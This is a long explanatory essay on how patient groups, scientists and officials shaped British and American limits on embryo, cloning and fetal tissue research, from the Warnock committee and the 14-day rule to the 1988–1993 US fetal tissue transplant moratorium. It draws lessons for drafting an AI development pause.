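# How patient advocacy coalitions have shaped limits on contested research

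## Patient groups, embryo research and the kinds of limit governments set

Since the 1980s governments have argued over how far scientists may go in using human embryos, fetal tissue and cloned cells. Patients and their families became among the most visible participants. Many wanted looser limits because they hoped the research would lead to treatments. Other people, including some with the same conditions, wanted tighter limits or distrusted the promises of treatment. Britain, the United States and Germany ended up with very different rules, ranging from criminal law to a budget provision.

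This history is relevant to proposals for an AI pause (a halt to developing the most advanced AI systems) because opponents of a pause also argue that delay will deprive patients of cures. Anyone drafting a pause would also have to write a limit that covers the work people object to without covering all related work, and this history includes several decades of attempts to do that.

### Cure and equal treatment

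A patient advocacy coalition is an alliance of disease charities, patients and families that lobbies on research policy, often together with scientists, universities and companies. These partners bring money and expertise, but they also have their own interests. Dresser (2003) pointed out in *Patient Advocates in Research* that some advocates take funding from drug companies or other sponsors whose interests differ from those of patients. Some advocates consult their members closely, while others rely mostly on their own assumptions about what would be best for members. A coalition's claims about what patients want may therefore reflect the views of only some patients.

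These coalitions mostly talk about cures, and Dresser, a law professor who works on medical ethics, thinks they often promise too much. They usually say that more money will bring cures, but practical results nearly always take many years and many false starts. Dresser's main example comes from the 1990s, when some women's health advocates pressed American insurers to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer, without solid evidence that it worked better than standard treatment. Many women then got the procedure outside research rather than join trials that might have assigned them to standard treatment. The trials took a very long time to fill, and their results showed that the transplants were no better.

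A disability rights organisation is a group, usually led by disabled people, that seeks equal treatment and inclusion rather than cures. Its members may have the same diagnoses as the people in a patient coalition, but where a charity raising money for spinal research sees the problem as the damaged cord, they attribute much of it to buildings without ramps and employers who won't hire wheelchair users. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), a sociologist's history of AIDS research, mentions people with muscular dystrophy who denounced the Jerry Lewis Telethon, a televised American fundraiser, with the chant "Power, not pity". Objecting to pity doesn't mean objecting to research, and many people support both kinds of group. Still, an organisation that exists to win equal treatment has no inherent reason to want looser research rules, and it has some reason to worry about science that treats lives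 like its members' as something to prevent.

Epstein doubts that anyone could have imagined the telethon protest before AIDS activists refused the role of victim, and many later groups borrowed from the same movement. In the late 1980s members of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, taught themselves enough about clinical trials to argue with researchers over trial design, while continuing to protest in the street. In May 1990 a thousand demonstrators came to the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and police arrested 82 of them. Anthony Fauci, whose institute ran the federal AIDS drug trials, eventually made every meeting of the trials network open and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular committee seat, over the objections of many researchers. Other patients took notice, and in 1991 more than 180 groups formed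 the National Breast Cancer Coalition. Within a year it had persuaded Congress to add $43 million to breast cancer research, an increase of almost 50 percent, and the following year it won $300 million more. Bernadine Healy, then director of NIH, said in 1992 that the AIDS activists had "created a template for all activist groups looking for a cure". The template fits some diseases less well than others. Dresser notes that research on Parkinson's or Alzheimer's, which are slow, degenerative and mostly strike late in life, is much less likely to produce a cure in time for the people campaigning for it.

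Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 to try to measure how lobbying by patient groups had affected American research budgets. Medical Xpress (2012), in *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research*, reported that Best combined NIH and Defense Department spending on each disease with death rates, disease nonprofits' tax records and records of which advocates had testified before Congress. The number of large disease advocacy nonprofits grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003. According to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*, for every $1,000 that groups spent on lobbying, the two agencies spent $25,000 more on the disease the next year.

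That number is a correlation and does not measure the return on a lobbying dollar, since charities may lobby hardest when Congress already looks willing to pay. The NIH budget was also growing fast in those years, which made it easier to give one disease more without taking it from another. In a separate study, *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat similarly found that lobbying over rare diseases was associated with stronger political support for them. A press release from NYU Stern, Hegde's business school, titled *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, gives the sample as 955 diseases. Its title makes a causal claim, while the paper's abstract uses the more careful "associated with".

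Best's other findings, about how officials thought, may matter more for the fights over embryos. Policymakers had once seen the general public as the beneficiary of research and had funded the scientists who made the best case. Under pressure from advocates, they came to see patients with particular diseases as the beneficiaries, and then to ask which patients deserved the money. Lung and liver cancer, which many people blame on smoking and drinking, got smaller funding increases than their death tolls and advocacy would predict. Pancreatic cancer patients faced a different problem, since they often die before they have time to tell their stories. Advocates for other diseases also complained that AIDS received more "dollars per death" than theirs did, and policymakers pushed NIH to match its spending more closely to mortality. It is doubtful how far NIH did so, since *The persistence of very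 low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (2024) reports that funding still tracks the harm done by each disease only very weakly.

All of this concerns the size of budgets. Campaigners for embryo research, unlike the breast cancer campaigners, had to persuade Congress that the research was morally acceptable, because the cells come from human embryos.

### Embryos, cloned embryos and fetal tissue

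A human embryo starts as one fertilised egg, about a tenth of a millimetre across. The egg divides repeatedly, and by about the fifth day it has become a blastocyst, a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells. The outer layer goes on to form the placenta, and a small clump of cells inside can form the body. In a pregnancy, the blastocyst starts to attach to the womb about a week after fertilisation. About a week later, a faint line of cells appears that marks the future head-to-tail axis. British law stops research on embryos at 14 days, close to when this line appears.

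Embryonic stem cells come from the inner clump of cells in a blastocyst. The blastocyst is often a surplus embryo, meaning one made for fertility treatment and no longer wanted for it. A researcher separates the inner cells from the outer layer, which normally destroys the embryo, and grows them in a dish under conditions that let them multiply without specialising. These cells can become any tissue in the body, which is why people with many different diseases took an interest in them.

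If the cells keep dividing, they become a cell line, which laboratories can freeze, copy and send to one another for years, so a single embryo can supply many experiments. A government can therefore treat making a line and using one as separate acts, as the United States still does. In a notice on its register of approved lines, NIH (2026) counted 503 that federally funded scientists may use, more than 200 of them carrying mutations linked to disease, and repeated that those scientists may not use its support to derive new lines from embryos.

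Cloning by nuclear transfer produces an embryo without fertilisation. A scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg, puts in the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, and stimulates the egg with electricity or chemicals. If the procedure works, the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. The embryo has almost the same DNA as the person who gave the body cell. The egg adds a little of its own DNA in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy.

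Research cloning means taking a cloned embryo apart at the blastocyst stage to obtain stem cells, which would match the patient, so the immune system might not reject them. Supporters called this therapeutic cloning. Reproductive cloning would mean placing the embryo in a womb to produce a child. The laboratory work is the same up to the blastocyst stage, so legislators who want to forbid one and allow the other have to base the law on the purpose of the work or on the transfer to the womb.

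Since the mid-2000s, scientists have also been able to return ordinary adult cells to a state much like that of embryonic stem cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, involves no embryo, and opponents of embryo research often point to them.

Fetal tissue is different from embryonic tissue, although the politics overlap. An embryo becomes a fetus at the end of the eighth week of pregnancy, according to *Fetal Tissue Research* (2015), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Much of the tissue in dispute comes from abortions. Another Congressional Research Service report, *Human Fetal Tissue Research*, explains that fetal cells are less specialised than adult cells and grow more readily in the laboratory. It also describes two cell lines from the 1960s, WI-38 and MRC-5, that manufacturers used to develop vaccines against rubella, chickenpox,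 shingles and hepatitis A. Researchers study fetal tissue to understand birth defects and to test whether drugs are toxic in pregnancy. Since the late 1920s, they have also tried transplanting it into patients. For decades the federal government paid for much of the laboratory work without controversy. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, dates the controversy to 1988, when scientists began putting fetal cells into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease.

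### Bans, moratoriums, funding restrictions and licences

A ban is a law that indefinitely forbids an activity. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, for example, makes it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose that doesn't serve its preservation.

A moratorium is a halt meant to last for a set time or until a stated condition is met. In January 2026 NIH stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry while it assesses whether scientists still need such cells. It invited public comments until April but set no date for finishing the assessment. This is a fairly loose condition, since NIH alone decides when the assessment is complete.

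A funding restriction withholds public money from research but leaves it legal with private money. A day before the stem cell notice, NIH (2026) announced that it would no longer fund research with fetal tissue from elective abortions, whether in its own laboratories or through grants and contracts. It had funded 77 such projects in fiscal year 2024. UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy* explains that the university's researchers may still use tissue from a miscarriage or stillbirth.

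Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal without permission from a regulator, which also sets the terms. In Britain, scientists need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority for each embryo research project. Unlike a funding restriction, this requirement covers private laboratories as well as public ones. In the United States, Congress can refuse on moral grounds to fund research, yet leave a company doing the same research with less supervision than a British university would have.

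Real rules mix these types, and their labels are unreliable. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, reports an order of October 2026. The headline calls the order a ban, but it is a funding restriction because it withholds the War Department's money and support, and it expires in October 2028, like a moratorium. Its scope (the acts, materials, purposes, dates, funders and people that a limit covers) depends heavily on the definition of an "elective" abortion. The term excludes abortions where the pregnancy endangered the woman's life or resulted from rape or incest, so the order doesn't cover tissue from them.

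### Telling whether a group made the difference

Even when a rule changes after a coalition forms and lobbies for it, the coalition may not have caused the change. The change may have been coming anyway, or the group may have formed because its founders saw it coming. The same problem arises with research budgets. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* compared 46 diseases and found that the best predictor of what NIH spent on each in 2019 was what it had spent 11 years earlier. If a charity lobbied in 2018 and got the funding it wanted in 2019, that funding may reflect a decision made in the previous decade.

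NIH defended its fetal tissue decision partly by noting that such research had declined steadily since 2019, while alternatives improved. But the first Trump administration restricted federal support for the research that same year. The Biden administration later lifted those restrictions, so they can't easily explain the whole decline, but because of them the decline is poor evidence that scientists had simply lost interest.

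Comparing countries gets around some of this. If two countries face the same science in the same years, and the one with the stronger patient coalition ends up with the looser law, the coalition looks like a plausible cause. But countries also differ in other ways that could affect their laws. Banchoff (2011), in *Embryo Politics*, followed four decades of debate in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, and stressed the role of national histories and institutions. Jasanoff and Metzler (2018), in *Borderlands of Life*, traced the differences between American, British and German treatment of laboratory embryos to each state's constitutional understanding of what it owes to human life. If they are right, a weak patient lobby in Germany might be as much a result of German law as a cause of it, because few charities will spend money on a fight they expect to lose. Comparing American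 states removes part of the problem, though states also differ in religion and party politics.

The remaining evidence is what decision-makers say influenced them. Healy's remark about the template is useful because Healy ran the agency that the activists were pressing. But officials have their own reasons for what they say. Fauci later said that having activists in the room helped on a practical level, to get a feel for "what would play in Peoria", which suggests that the committee seats were convenient for the institute as well as a victory for ACT UP. Politicians would usually rather say that a sick child influenced them than admit to the influence of a biotechnology company or a party whip.

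Officials can also invoke patients whether or not any patient group asked them to. When NIH sought comments in January 2026 on reducing the use of embryonic stem cells, it titled the announcement "NIH Proposes Embryonic Stem Cell Research Shift to Put Patients First" (NIH, 2026). Earlier patient coalitions had used much the same appeal to get research on those cells funded. An official's account deserves more trust when it was awkward for the official to give, or when letters and minutes from the time match it.

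## Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory and place the resulting embryo in the womb. No British law dealt with embryos outside the body, so in 1982 the government asked Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to chair a committee of inquiry. In July 1984 the committee recommended allowing research on embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation.

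### A line anyone could count

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the decision from files that the government released in 2016. On 9 November 1983 the committee's members spent a whole day on embryo experiments, starting with a count of the letters they had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos. There was no sign in the letters that infertile couples were already organising.

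The civil servants who ran the inquiry had listed possible cut-off points: day five or six, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb; day 11 or 12, when it finishes; and day 14. A Home Office inspector had suggested day 20. Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, explained the stages of development to the members. Only a small disc of the early embryo's cells becomes the fetus, and around day 14 a head-to-tail line called the primitive streak appears in that disc. Until then, nobody can tell whether the disc will produce no streak, one, or two, in which case there would be identical twins. Jenny Croft, the inquiry's secretary, thought this argument about individuality had persuaded most of the committee.

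Warnock still wanted a number. In a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, she explained that any stage of development would be open to dispute, because another scientist might propose a more important stage or somebody might plead that a particular embryo was developing late. Days, however, could be crossed off on a calendar. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) repeats her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". But Croft, also interviewed in 2008, doubted that the limit was "a justifiable position intellectually".

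The law that followed forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest. Inspectors can use laboratory records to check that the 14-day limit was met, and scientists can know in advance what would be a crime.

The limit also barely restricted researchers, because in 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. Legislators could promise the public a firm limit without stopping any experiment that was then possible. Even so, seven of the 16 committee members dissented over research, some of them objecting only to creating embryos for research.

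### Powell's bill

Parliament at first leaned towards a much stricter limit. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke about the report that autumn opposed embryo research. In December 1984 Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to place it in a patient. The bill would also have required doctors to get a minister's permission for each woman they treated with IVF (Thatcher, 1985, *Reply from the Rt Hon Mrs Margaret Thatcher MP to constituents*).

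This was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills get very little debating time. In a talk reported in Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here*, Peter Braude, a fertility doctor who campaigned against Powell, said that anti-abortion MPs withdrew their own bills to move Powell's up the queue. On 15 February 1985, Powell's bill passed its second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, by 238 to 66.

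Braude had just begun five years of work on human and animal embryos with Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt at Cambridge, funded with public money by the Medical Research Council (MRC). Powell's bill would have outlawed much of this work. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces the campaign through archives, but its second author is the same Martin Johnson, so it is partly a participant's account. The three scientists started writing to MPs and newspapers in November 1984. They then joined forces with Joanna Chambers of the Birth Control Campaign, which had good political contacts, and with the Women's Reproductive Rights Centre. After the February vote, the MRC assigned a member of staff to help, and scientists sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night, briefing MPs on amendments.

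When the Powell bill came back to the full House in May, its opponents made long speeches to prevent a vote. A later adviser to Parliament on embryo law, writing for the Progress Educational Trust, called the February result "a massive defeat for any sort of embryo research" and attributed the bill's failure to these speeches. On 7 June the bill's supporters tried and failed to get more time, which ministers could have given them but chose not to. *Nature*'s report, which Theodosiou and Johnson cite, had the headline "government stops Powell bill".

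Patients played a small part that day. MPs presented 13 petitions against the bill, with 4,065 signatures in all. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 June 1985 vol 80 cc603-6* (1985), part of the official record of Parliament, includes two on behalf of IVF patients at Bourn Hall, the clinic founded by Louise Brown's doctors, with 22 and 29 signatures. The petitions may have helped most by taking up debating time. It was a Friday, when debate on private members' bills ends at half past two, and MPs were still presenting petitions after two o'clock.

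### How Progress joined two groups of patients

Powell approved of testing IVF embryos for inherited disease, which doctors now call preimplantation genetic diagnosis. The doctor removes one or more cells from each embryo, tests them, and places only unaffected embryos in the womb. Powell insisted that his bill would allow this, but a health department official warned him that the technique would first need research, which the bill might forbid. Some of his allies disliked the testing itself. David Poole, who chaired an association of anti-abortion lawyers, withdrew his support because doctors would be able to discard embryos with a "genetic imperfection".

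Until then scientists had shown little interest in the test. A review article that McLaren finished in July 1984 treated it as a last resort because it would lower the already poor success rate of IVF. In March 1985, a month after Powell's victory, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that the means to do it were "just around the corner". Theodosiou and Johnson argue that Powell, by challenging scientists to name the research his bill would stop, pushed them into doing it. They don't think any technical advance explains the change. The first successful team used a method that copies tiny amounts of DNA until there is enough to test, but this method first appeared in print in December 1985 and still needed far more than one cell. Work on the test picked up quickly from 1986.

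The lobby became a permanent organisation, the Progress Campaign for Research into Human Reproduction, in November 1985. The scientists and doctors in the lobby included Braude, Johnson, McLaren, the embryologist David Whittingham, the fertility specialist Robert Winston and the president of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, Callum Macnaughton. Peter Thurnham, one of the MPs on their side, corresponded with Powell about what the bill would do to IVF. Medical charities, patients and pro-choice women's groups joined the alliance, and the disability charities Mencap, Sense and Mind supported it. Parents had founded both Mencap, for people with learning disabilities, and Sense, for deafblind people. Their backing for what Progress called the prevention of handicap is therefore good evidence of what many families wanted, but much weaker evidence of disabled people's own views.

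Infertile couples needed better IVF. Couples with an inherited disease in the family could usually conceive without help, but the available tests came during pregnancy, and a bad result left them to choose between an abortion and a seriously ill child. Better IVF and embryo testing both depended on research with embryos, so a ban would hurt both groups, and Progress could speak for them together.

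Over time, Progress put families affected by genetic disease first. A briefing it sent to every MP in January 1988 had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on preventing handicap. This was probably good tactics. In an April 1985 Marplan poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 percent to 51 percent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Parliament was also debating the time limit for abortion in those years, and MPs who supported research could tell colleagues worried about late abortions that embryo testing would prevent some.

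### The 1990 Act

In 1985 the MRC and the Royal College set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which had no legal power but inspected laboratories and issued licences, giving ministers a working model to copy. In a government consultation that opened in December 1986, 70 percent of responses favoured a statutory authority of the kind Warnock had proposed. When the government introduced legislation, it gave members a free vote between a clause that banned embryo research and one that allowed it for listed purposes.

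The House of Lords voted for research in February 1990, by 234 to 80. In April, five days before the Commons vote, Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. The team had treated five couples at risk of passing on diseases that mainly affect boys. They took one cell from each embryo on the third day, looked for DNA found only on the male Y chromosome, and transferred female embryos. Ten rounds of treatment led to two pregnancies, both with twins. The Commons then voted for research by 364 to 193.

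Winston said the announcement had "decisively altered" opinion in Parliament, and Braude called its timing "fortuitous". If Theodosiou and Johnson are right about why scientists took up the test, the timing was less accidental than Braude suggested. The announcement's effect is also easy to exaggerate, since the Lords had already voted the same way by nearly three to one.

Between 1985 and 1990, Commons votes against embryo research fell only from 238 to 193, while votes in favour rose from 66 to 364. Fewer than half of all MPs had voted on Powell's bill in 1985, so most of the change must have come from MPs who had not voted then or had entered Parliament since. The number of converted opponents may have been quite small.

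The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law in November 1990, allowed research licences for five purposes: improving infertility treatment, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, developing contraception, and detecting genetic or chromosomal abnormalities in embryos before implantation. These purposes covered the concerns of both patient groups in the Progress campaign.

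The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research, and made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The HFEA included members from outside medicine. Ruth Deech, a lawyer who later chaired it, recalled serving with a bishop, a rabbi and an actress, according to Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff who carry out embryo testing, describes the creation of the HFEA as crucial to passing the Act because it made scientists accountable to the public. Progress closed after its victory, and in 1992 the Progress Educational Trust took over its educational work, according to AIM25's *PROGRESS Campaign for Research into Human Reproduction*, an archive catalogue.

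### Serious disease and hybrid embryos

None of the five purposes covered diseases such as Parkinson's or diabetes. This mattered little until 1998, when American scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, which gave a much larger group of patients an interest in embryo research. The 1990 Act let ministers add purposes through regulations, which Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. In 2000, an expert group under Liam Donaldson, the government's chief medical officer, recommended using this power. The regulations, in force from January 2001, added research into embryo development, serious disease and its treatment, and left the 14-day limit unchanged. The Commons approved them by 366 to 174, and the Lords voted by 212 to 92 against waiting for a select committee to study the matter. Parliament again used regulations in 2015 to permit mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment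 that uses a donor's healthy mitochondria.

The next dispute came from a shortage of human eggs. In 2006 scientists at Newcastle University and King's College London asked the HFEA to let them use eggs from animals such as cows. They planned to clone human cells by transferring their nuclei into these eggs, then take stem cells from the resulting embryos, whose DNA would be almost entirely human. That December the government proposed to ban such embryos, citing public unease, though it wanted the power to allow exceptions later.

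Scientists and medical charities objected to the proposed ban on human-animal hybrid embryos. The Association of Medical Research Charities and the Genetic Interest Group, an alliance of charities for inherited conditions, campaigned for the research on behalf of more than 200 member organisations. They argued that the cells could help explain diseases that had no good treatment. The Commons science committee criticised the ban in the spring of 2007, and by May the government had published a draft bill that allowed the main type of hybrid under licence. In May 2008 the Commons rejected a complete ban on human-animal embryos by 336 to 176, and a narrower ban on "true" hybrids, made from the egg of one species and the sperm of the other, by 286 to 223. According to the HFEA, the law now applies the 14-day limit to human-animal embryos too, under the name "admixed".

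Patient organisations were far more prominent here than they had been in 1985. But ministers gave way within about five months of proposing the ban, a full year before MPs voted. During those months, scientists, a parliamentary committee and the charities all pressed for the same change. The charities may have made the new policy easier for MPs to defend, but there is less reason to think that they alone caused it.

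### Were patients decisive?

Historians mostly give the leading role in these events to people other than patient advocates. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, in an influential account of the 1980s debates, emphasised embryo testing and argued that supporters convinced MPs it could more or less eradicate many genetic disorders. He found that by 1989, 75 percent of the pro-research speakers in the Lords made significant reference to genetic disease and only 50 percent to infertility treatment.

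Theodosiou and Johnson agree that testing was important but found that supporters of research had used the argument from the start. All but one of the 11 MPs who spoke for research in February 1985 mentioned controlling genetic disease, after briefings from the scientists. They still lost by 172 votes, so the argument can't have been enough by itself. By 1990, IVF was more familiar, a licensing system was already running, and the government had brought in its own bill with proper time for debate.

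Franklin credits the 14-day limit to Warnock and McLaren, who found a rule that a divided committee could accept and then lobbied for it almost constantly for six years. The committee's proposals passed into law with few changes. Jasanoff and Metzler noted that the HFEA approved one contested technique after another following extensive public consultation. They thought this might be why Britain avoided the uproar seen in Germany and the United States. The fight over hybrids was louder than their account suggests, but it ended in a settled law.

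Scientists were lobbying in November 1984, and the charities and patients joined later. These dates support the accounts that put scientists at the centre, although those accounts deserve some suspicion because Braude and Johnson are describing their own campaign. The Progress Educational Trust would have had every reason to advertise a patient-led origin, but it also describes the original campaign as "a group of scientists and clinicians". The campaign's best argument was about patients, and some of them helped to make it. Nothing in the record suggests that patients ran the campaign or that it would have collapsed without their organisations.

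### The proposal to go past 14 days

Scientists can now keep embryos alive up to the 14-day limit, so for the first time it is stopping work they want to do. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to go up to 28 days. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* says this would need a change in the law. Raising the number of days wouldn't be enough, because the law also stops research when the primitive streak appears.

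In the Lords debate of June 2026, Deech suggested giving ministers the power to extend the limit by regulations, as they had done with the permitted purposes of research. Baroness Blake replied for the government that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament, according to Hansard.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would let scientists study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the formation of the first organs. The council expects the research to reduce miscarriages and improve IVF. It also recommended that researchers justify a specific time limit for each project going past 14 days, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence.

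Both sides say that the public agrees with them. Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, cites an HFEA consultation in which 4,779 members of the public answered a question on loosening the controls and 97 percent of them were opposed. Those people chose to respond, as did the people who wrote to Warnock. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes an exercise in which 70 people, chosen to broadly reflect the population, spent 15 hours on the subject, partly with scientists and people who had donated embryos. Most supported some extension or change. Deliberation of this kind better shows what people think once they know the details, but the result depends heavily on who explains those details. pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026) reports that Right To Life UK also complains that the Nuffield Council's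 citizens' summit never voted on whether to scrap the current limit.

The Progress Educational Trust, the charity that descends from Progress, again supports the researchers. In the trust's *PET in the news*, its director, Sarah Norcross, welcomed the 28-day proposal, partly because it would allow more use of the embryos that fertility patients donate. The trust also argues that the present limit deters scientists from planning work that comes close to day 14. However, it advocates for research and public education more than for any group of patients, and most of the public case for a longer limit has come from scientists and the regulator.

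Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objects to how that case uses patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor argues that scientists once promised cures from embryonic stem cells for all kinds of diseases, and that those claims now seem exaggerated. Smajdor adds that the people making the new promises are those who stand to gain most directly. But Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, argues that studying congenital conditions and miscarriage requires looking at the stages of development where they begin. Fogarty also notes that the Nuffield Council deliberately included people with experience of the treatments in its public dialogues.

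## The American moratorium on fetal tissue transplants

In late 1987, while British scientists were campaigning for a licensing law, researchers at NIH asked for permission to use federal money to put nerve cells from aborted fetuses into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys the neurons that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. The standard drug, levodopa, works less well over time. Fetal cells adapt to new surroundings and provoke a weaker immune reaction than adult cells, so the researchers hoped they could replace the lost neurons.

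James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, had the authority to approve the study. Childress's *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel* reports that he instead referred it to NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and warned that the press might accuse the department of encouraging abortions. On 22 March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, withheld approval and halted federal funding for such transplants until outside advisers answered ten questions, most of them about abortion.

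*Bioethical Catch-22* (Maroney, 1993) explains that the moratorium withheld federal money only from transplanting tissue from induced abortions into people. Scientists could still use federal money to transplant tissue from miscarriages or ectopic pregnancies (those outside the womb) and to study fetal tissue of any origin in the laboratory. In fiscal year 1987, NIH had made 116 grants and contracts involving fetal tissue, few of which involved transplants. Teams at Yale and the University of Colorado carried out transplants with private money during the moratorium.

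### What the panel advised

NIH appointed a 21-member panel chaired by Arlin Adams, a retired federal judge and Republican who opposed abortion. Supporters of the research worried about the strong opponents of abortion on the panel, while critics thought NIH had picked a majority that already agreed with it. This account comes from Childress, a professor of religious studies who served on the panel and largely agreed with the majority.

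Two of the dissenters, James Bopp and the theologian James Burtchaell, argued that researchers who relied on abortion clinics for tissue became partners in the abortions, whatever their private views on abortion. Burtchaell compared them to a banker who takes drug dealers' deposits because the money will help the town. The majority replied that surgeons transplant organs from murder victims without approving of murder. This answers the charge of approval better than that of partnership, because researchers would have a continuing arrangement with the clinics, while hospitals have none with murderers.

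The panel also argued about whether transplants would lead to more abortions, but neither side had good evidence. The majority noted that women had been able to donate fetal tissue to research for 30 years with no sign of any effect. Eleven members signed a statement adding that even some increase wouldn't settle the matter, because society builds roads and bridges knowing that some people will die. David Bleich, a rabbi who dissented, rejected this comparison because the benefits of transplants, which were still experimental, were uncertain and distant, while he considered the extra abortions certain.

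Eighteen members eventually agreed that the source of the tissue was morally relevant but that using it was "acceptable public policy", because abortion was legal and the medical goals were important. They attached conditions meant to separate a woman's decision to have an abortion from her decision to donate. In December 1988 a standing committee that advised the NIH director unanimously accepted the report and recommended lifting the moratorium.

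### Why the halt continued

The advisers had answered Windom's questions, but the Reagan administration left office without acting. In November 1989 Louis Sullivan, the new health secretary, extended the halt indefinitely.

Sullivan believed the research would increase the number of abortions. He wrote that many women were uncertain about having one, and that the thought of helping a patient would persuade some of them to go ahead. He also doubted that clinics could, in practice, keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to abort. Fetal tissue deteriorates quickly, so a clinic would often have to ask about donation before the abortion. Successful transplants would create demand for more tissue. Research could continue with private money.

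Adams, the panel's anti-abortion chairman, had already objected to leaving the research to private funders. He warned that without federal money, much of it would have no supervision or guidelines. He argued that providing federal funding with conditions would protect women and fetuses better than providing none.

The panel's evidence could hardly have persuaded the department's officials, because they weren't weighing the number of abortions against the benefits. James Mason, Windom's successor, said the department would oppose funding "if just one additional fetus were lost" because of the appeal of donating. Politics may also have mattered, since Sullivan's nomination had run into trouble partly over doubts about his position on abortion. Ted Weiss, a Democratic congressman from New York, called the indefinite moratorium a disguised ban that let the department avoid the public scrutiny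 a permanent rule would bring. One of the department's lawyers conceded that extending the moratorium without formal rule-making had a "shaky legal base".

### The campaign for repeal

Patients with diabetes also had an interest in the research because fetal pancreatic cells might produce insulin. By 1989 the Juvenile Diabetes Foundation, a charity set up by parents of diabetic children, was lobbying, and it cited the NIH panel in testimony opposing a state ban on fetal tissue research (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 1989). By then, at least 30 Americans were living with fetal pancreatic transplants, and researchers expected many of them to need less insulin. In 1991 Joan Samuelson, a California lawyer with Parkinson's, founded the Parkinson's Action Network, which made repeal one of its first causes.

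Medical organisations lobbied alongside them. In January 1990, 32 of them, including the American Medical Association, wrote to Sullivan that the moratorium ignored "the suffering of millions of Americans". After a repeal bill failed in 1990, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, wrote repeal into a bill renewing NIH's programmes, so that opponents of fetal tissue research would have to vote against medical research in general. In June 1991 an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Getting Politics Out of Medicine*, listed Parkinson's, diabetes, spinal injuries, epilepsy, muscular dystrophy and haemophilia among the conditions that fetal tissue research could help treat.

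The evidence that the transplants worked was thin. A Swedish patient and an American one had improved after transplants, but a neurologist who surveyed the international reports in 1990 called the data worthless. At a Senate hearing in 1991, the Reverend Guy Walden, whose child had received a fetal transplant before birth, argued for repeal. But Maroney noted that Walden had left out that the tissue came from an ectopic pregnancy, which the moratorium had never covered.

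Still, the campaign won over some people who opposed abortion. Human Life Review, an anti-abortion journal, complained that many "victims of disease" had joined forces with the abortion lobby because of unproven promises. It counted Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican senator whose daughter had diabetes, among the anti-abortion legislators whom the health argument had confused.

The House passed the bill in July 1991 by 274 to 144, and the Senate passed it in April 1992 by 87 to 10. In May President George H. W. Bush offered an alternative, a federal bank of tissue from miscarriages and ectopic pregnancies. Senator Edward Kennedy called it a sham. Senator Orrin Hatch produced letters from researchers who estimated that 5 to 7 percent of miscarriages would yield usable tissue, not much below the 6 to 9 percent they gave for induced abortions. Bush vetoed the bill on 23 June. The House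 then voted 271 to 156 to override the veto, 14 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Waxman introduced a new version built around Bush's tissue bank, but the administration also objected to it, and a Senate filibuster blocked it in October.

### How much the election mattered

Bill Clinton had promised to end the moratorium, and did so on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office. The order mentioned Parkinson's, Alzheimer's, diabetes and leukaemia, much as the patient groups would have. But Clinton signed it on the twentieth anniversary of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion nationally, along with orders undoing several other abortion restrictions. Given his views on abortion, he would probably have lifted the moratorium even if no patients had testified.

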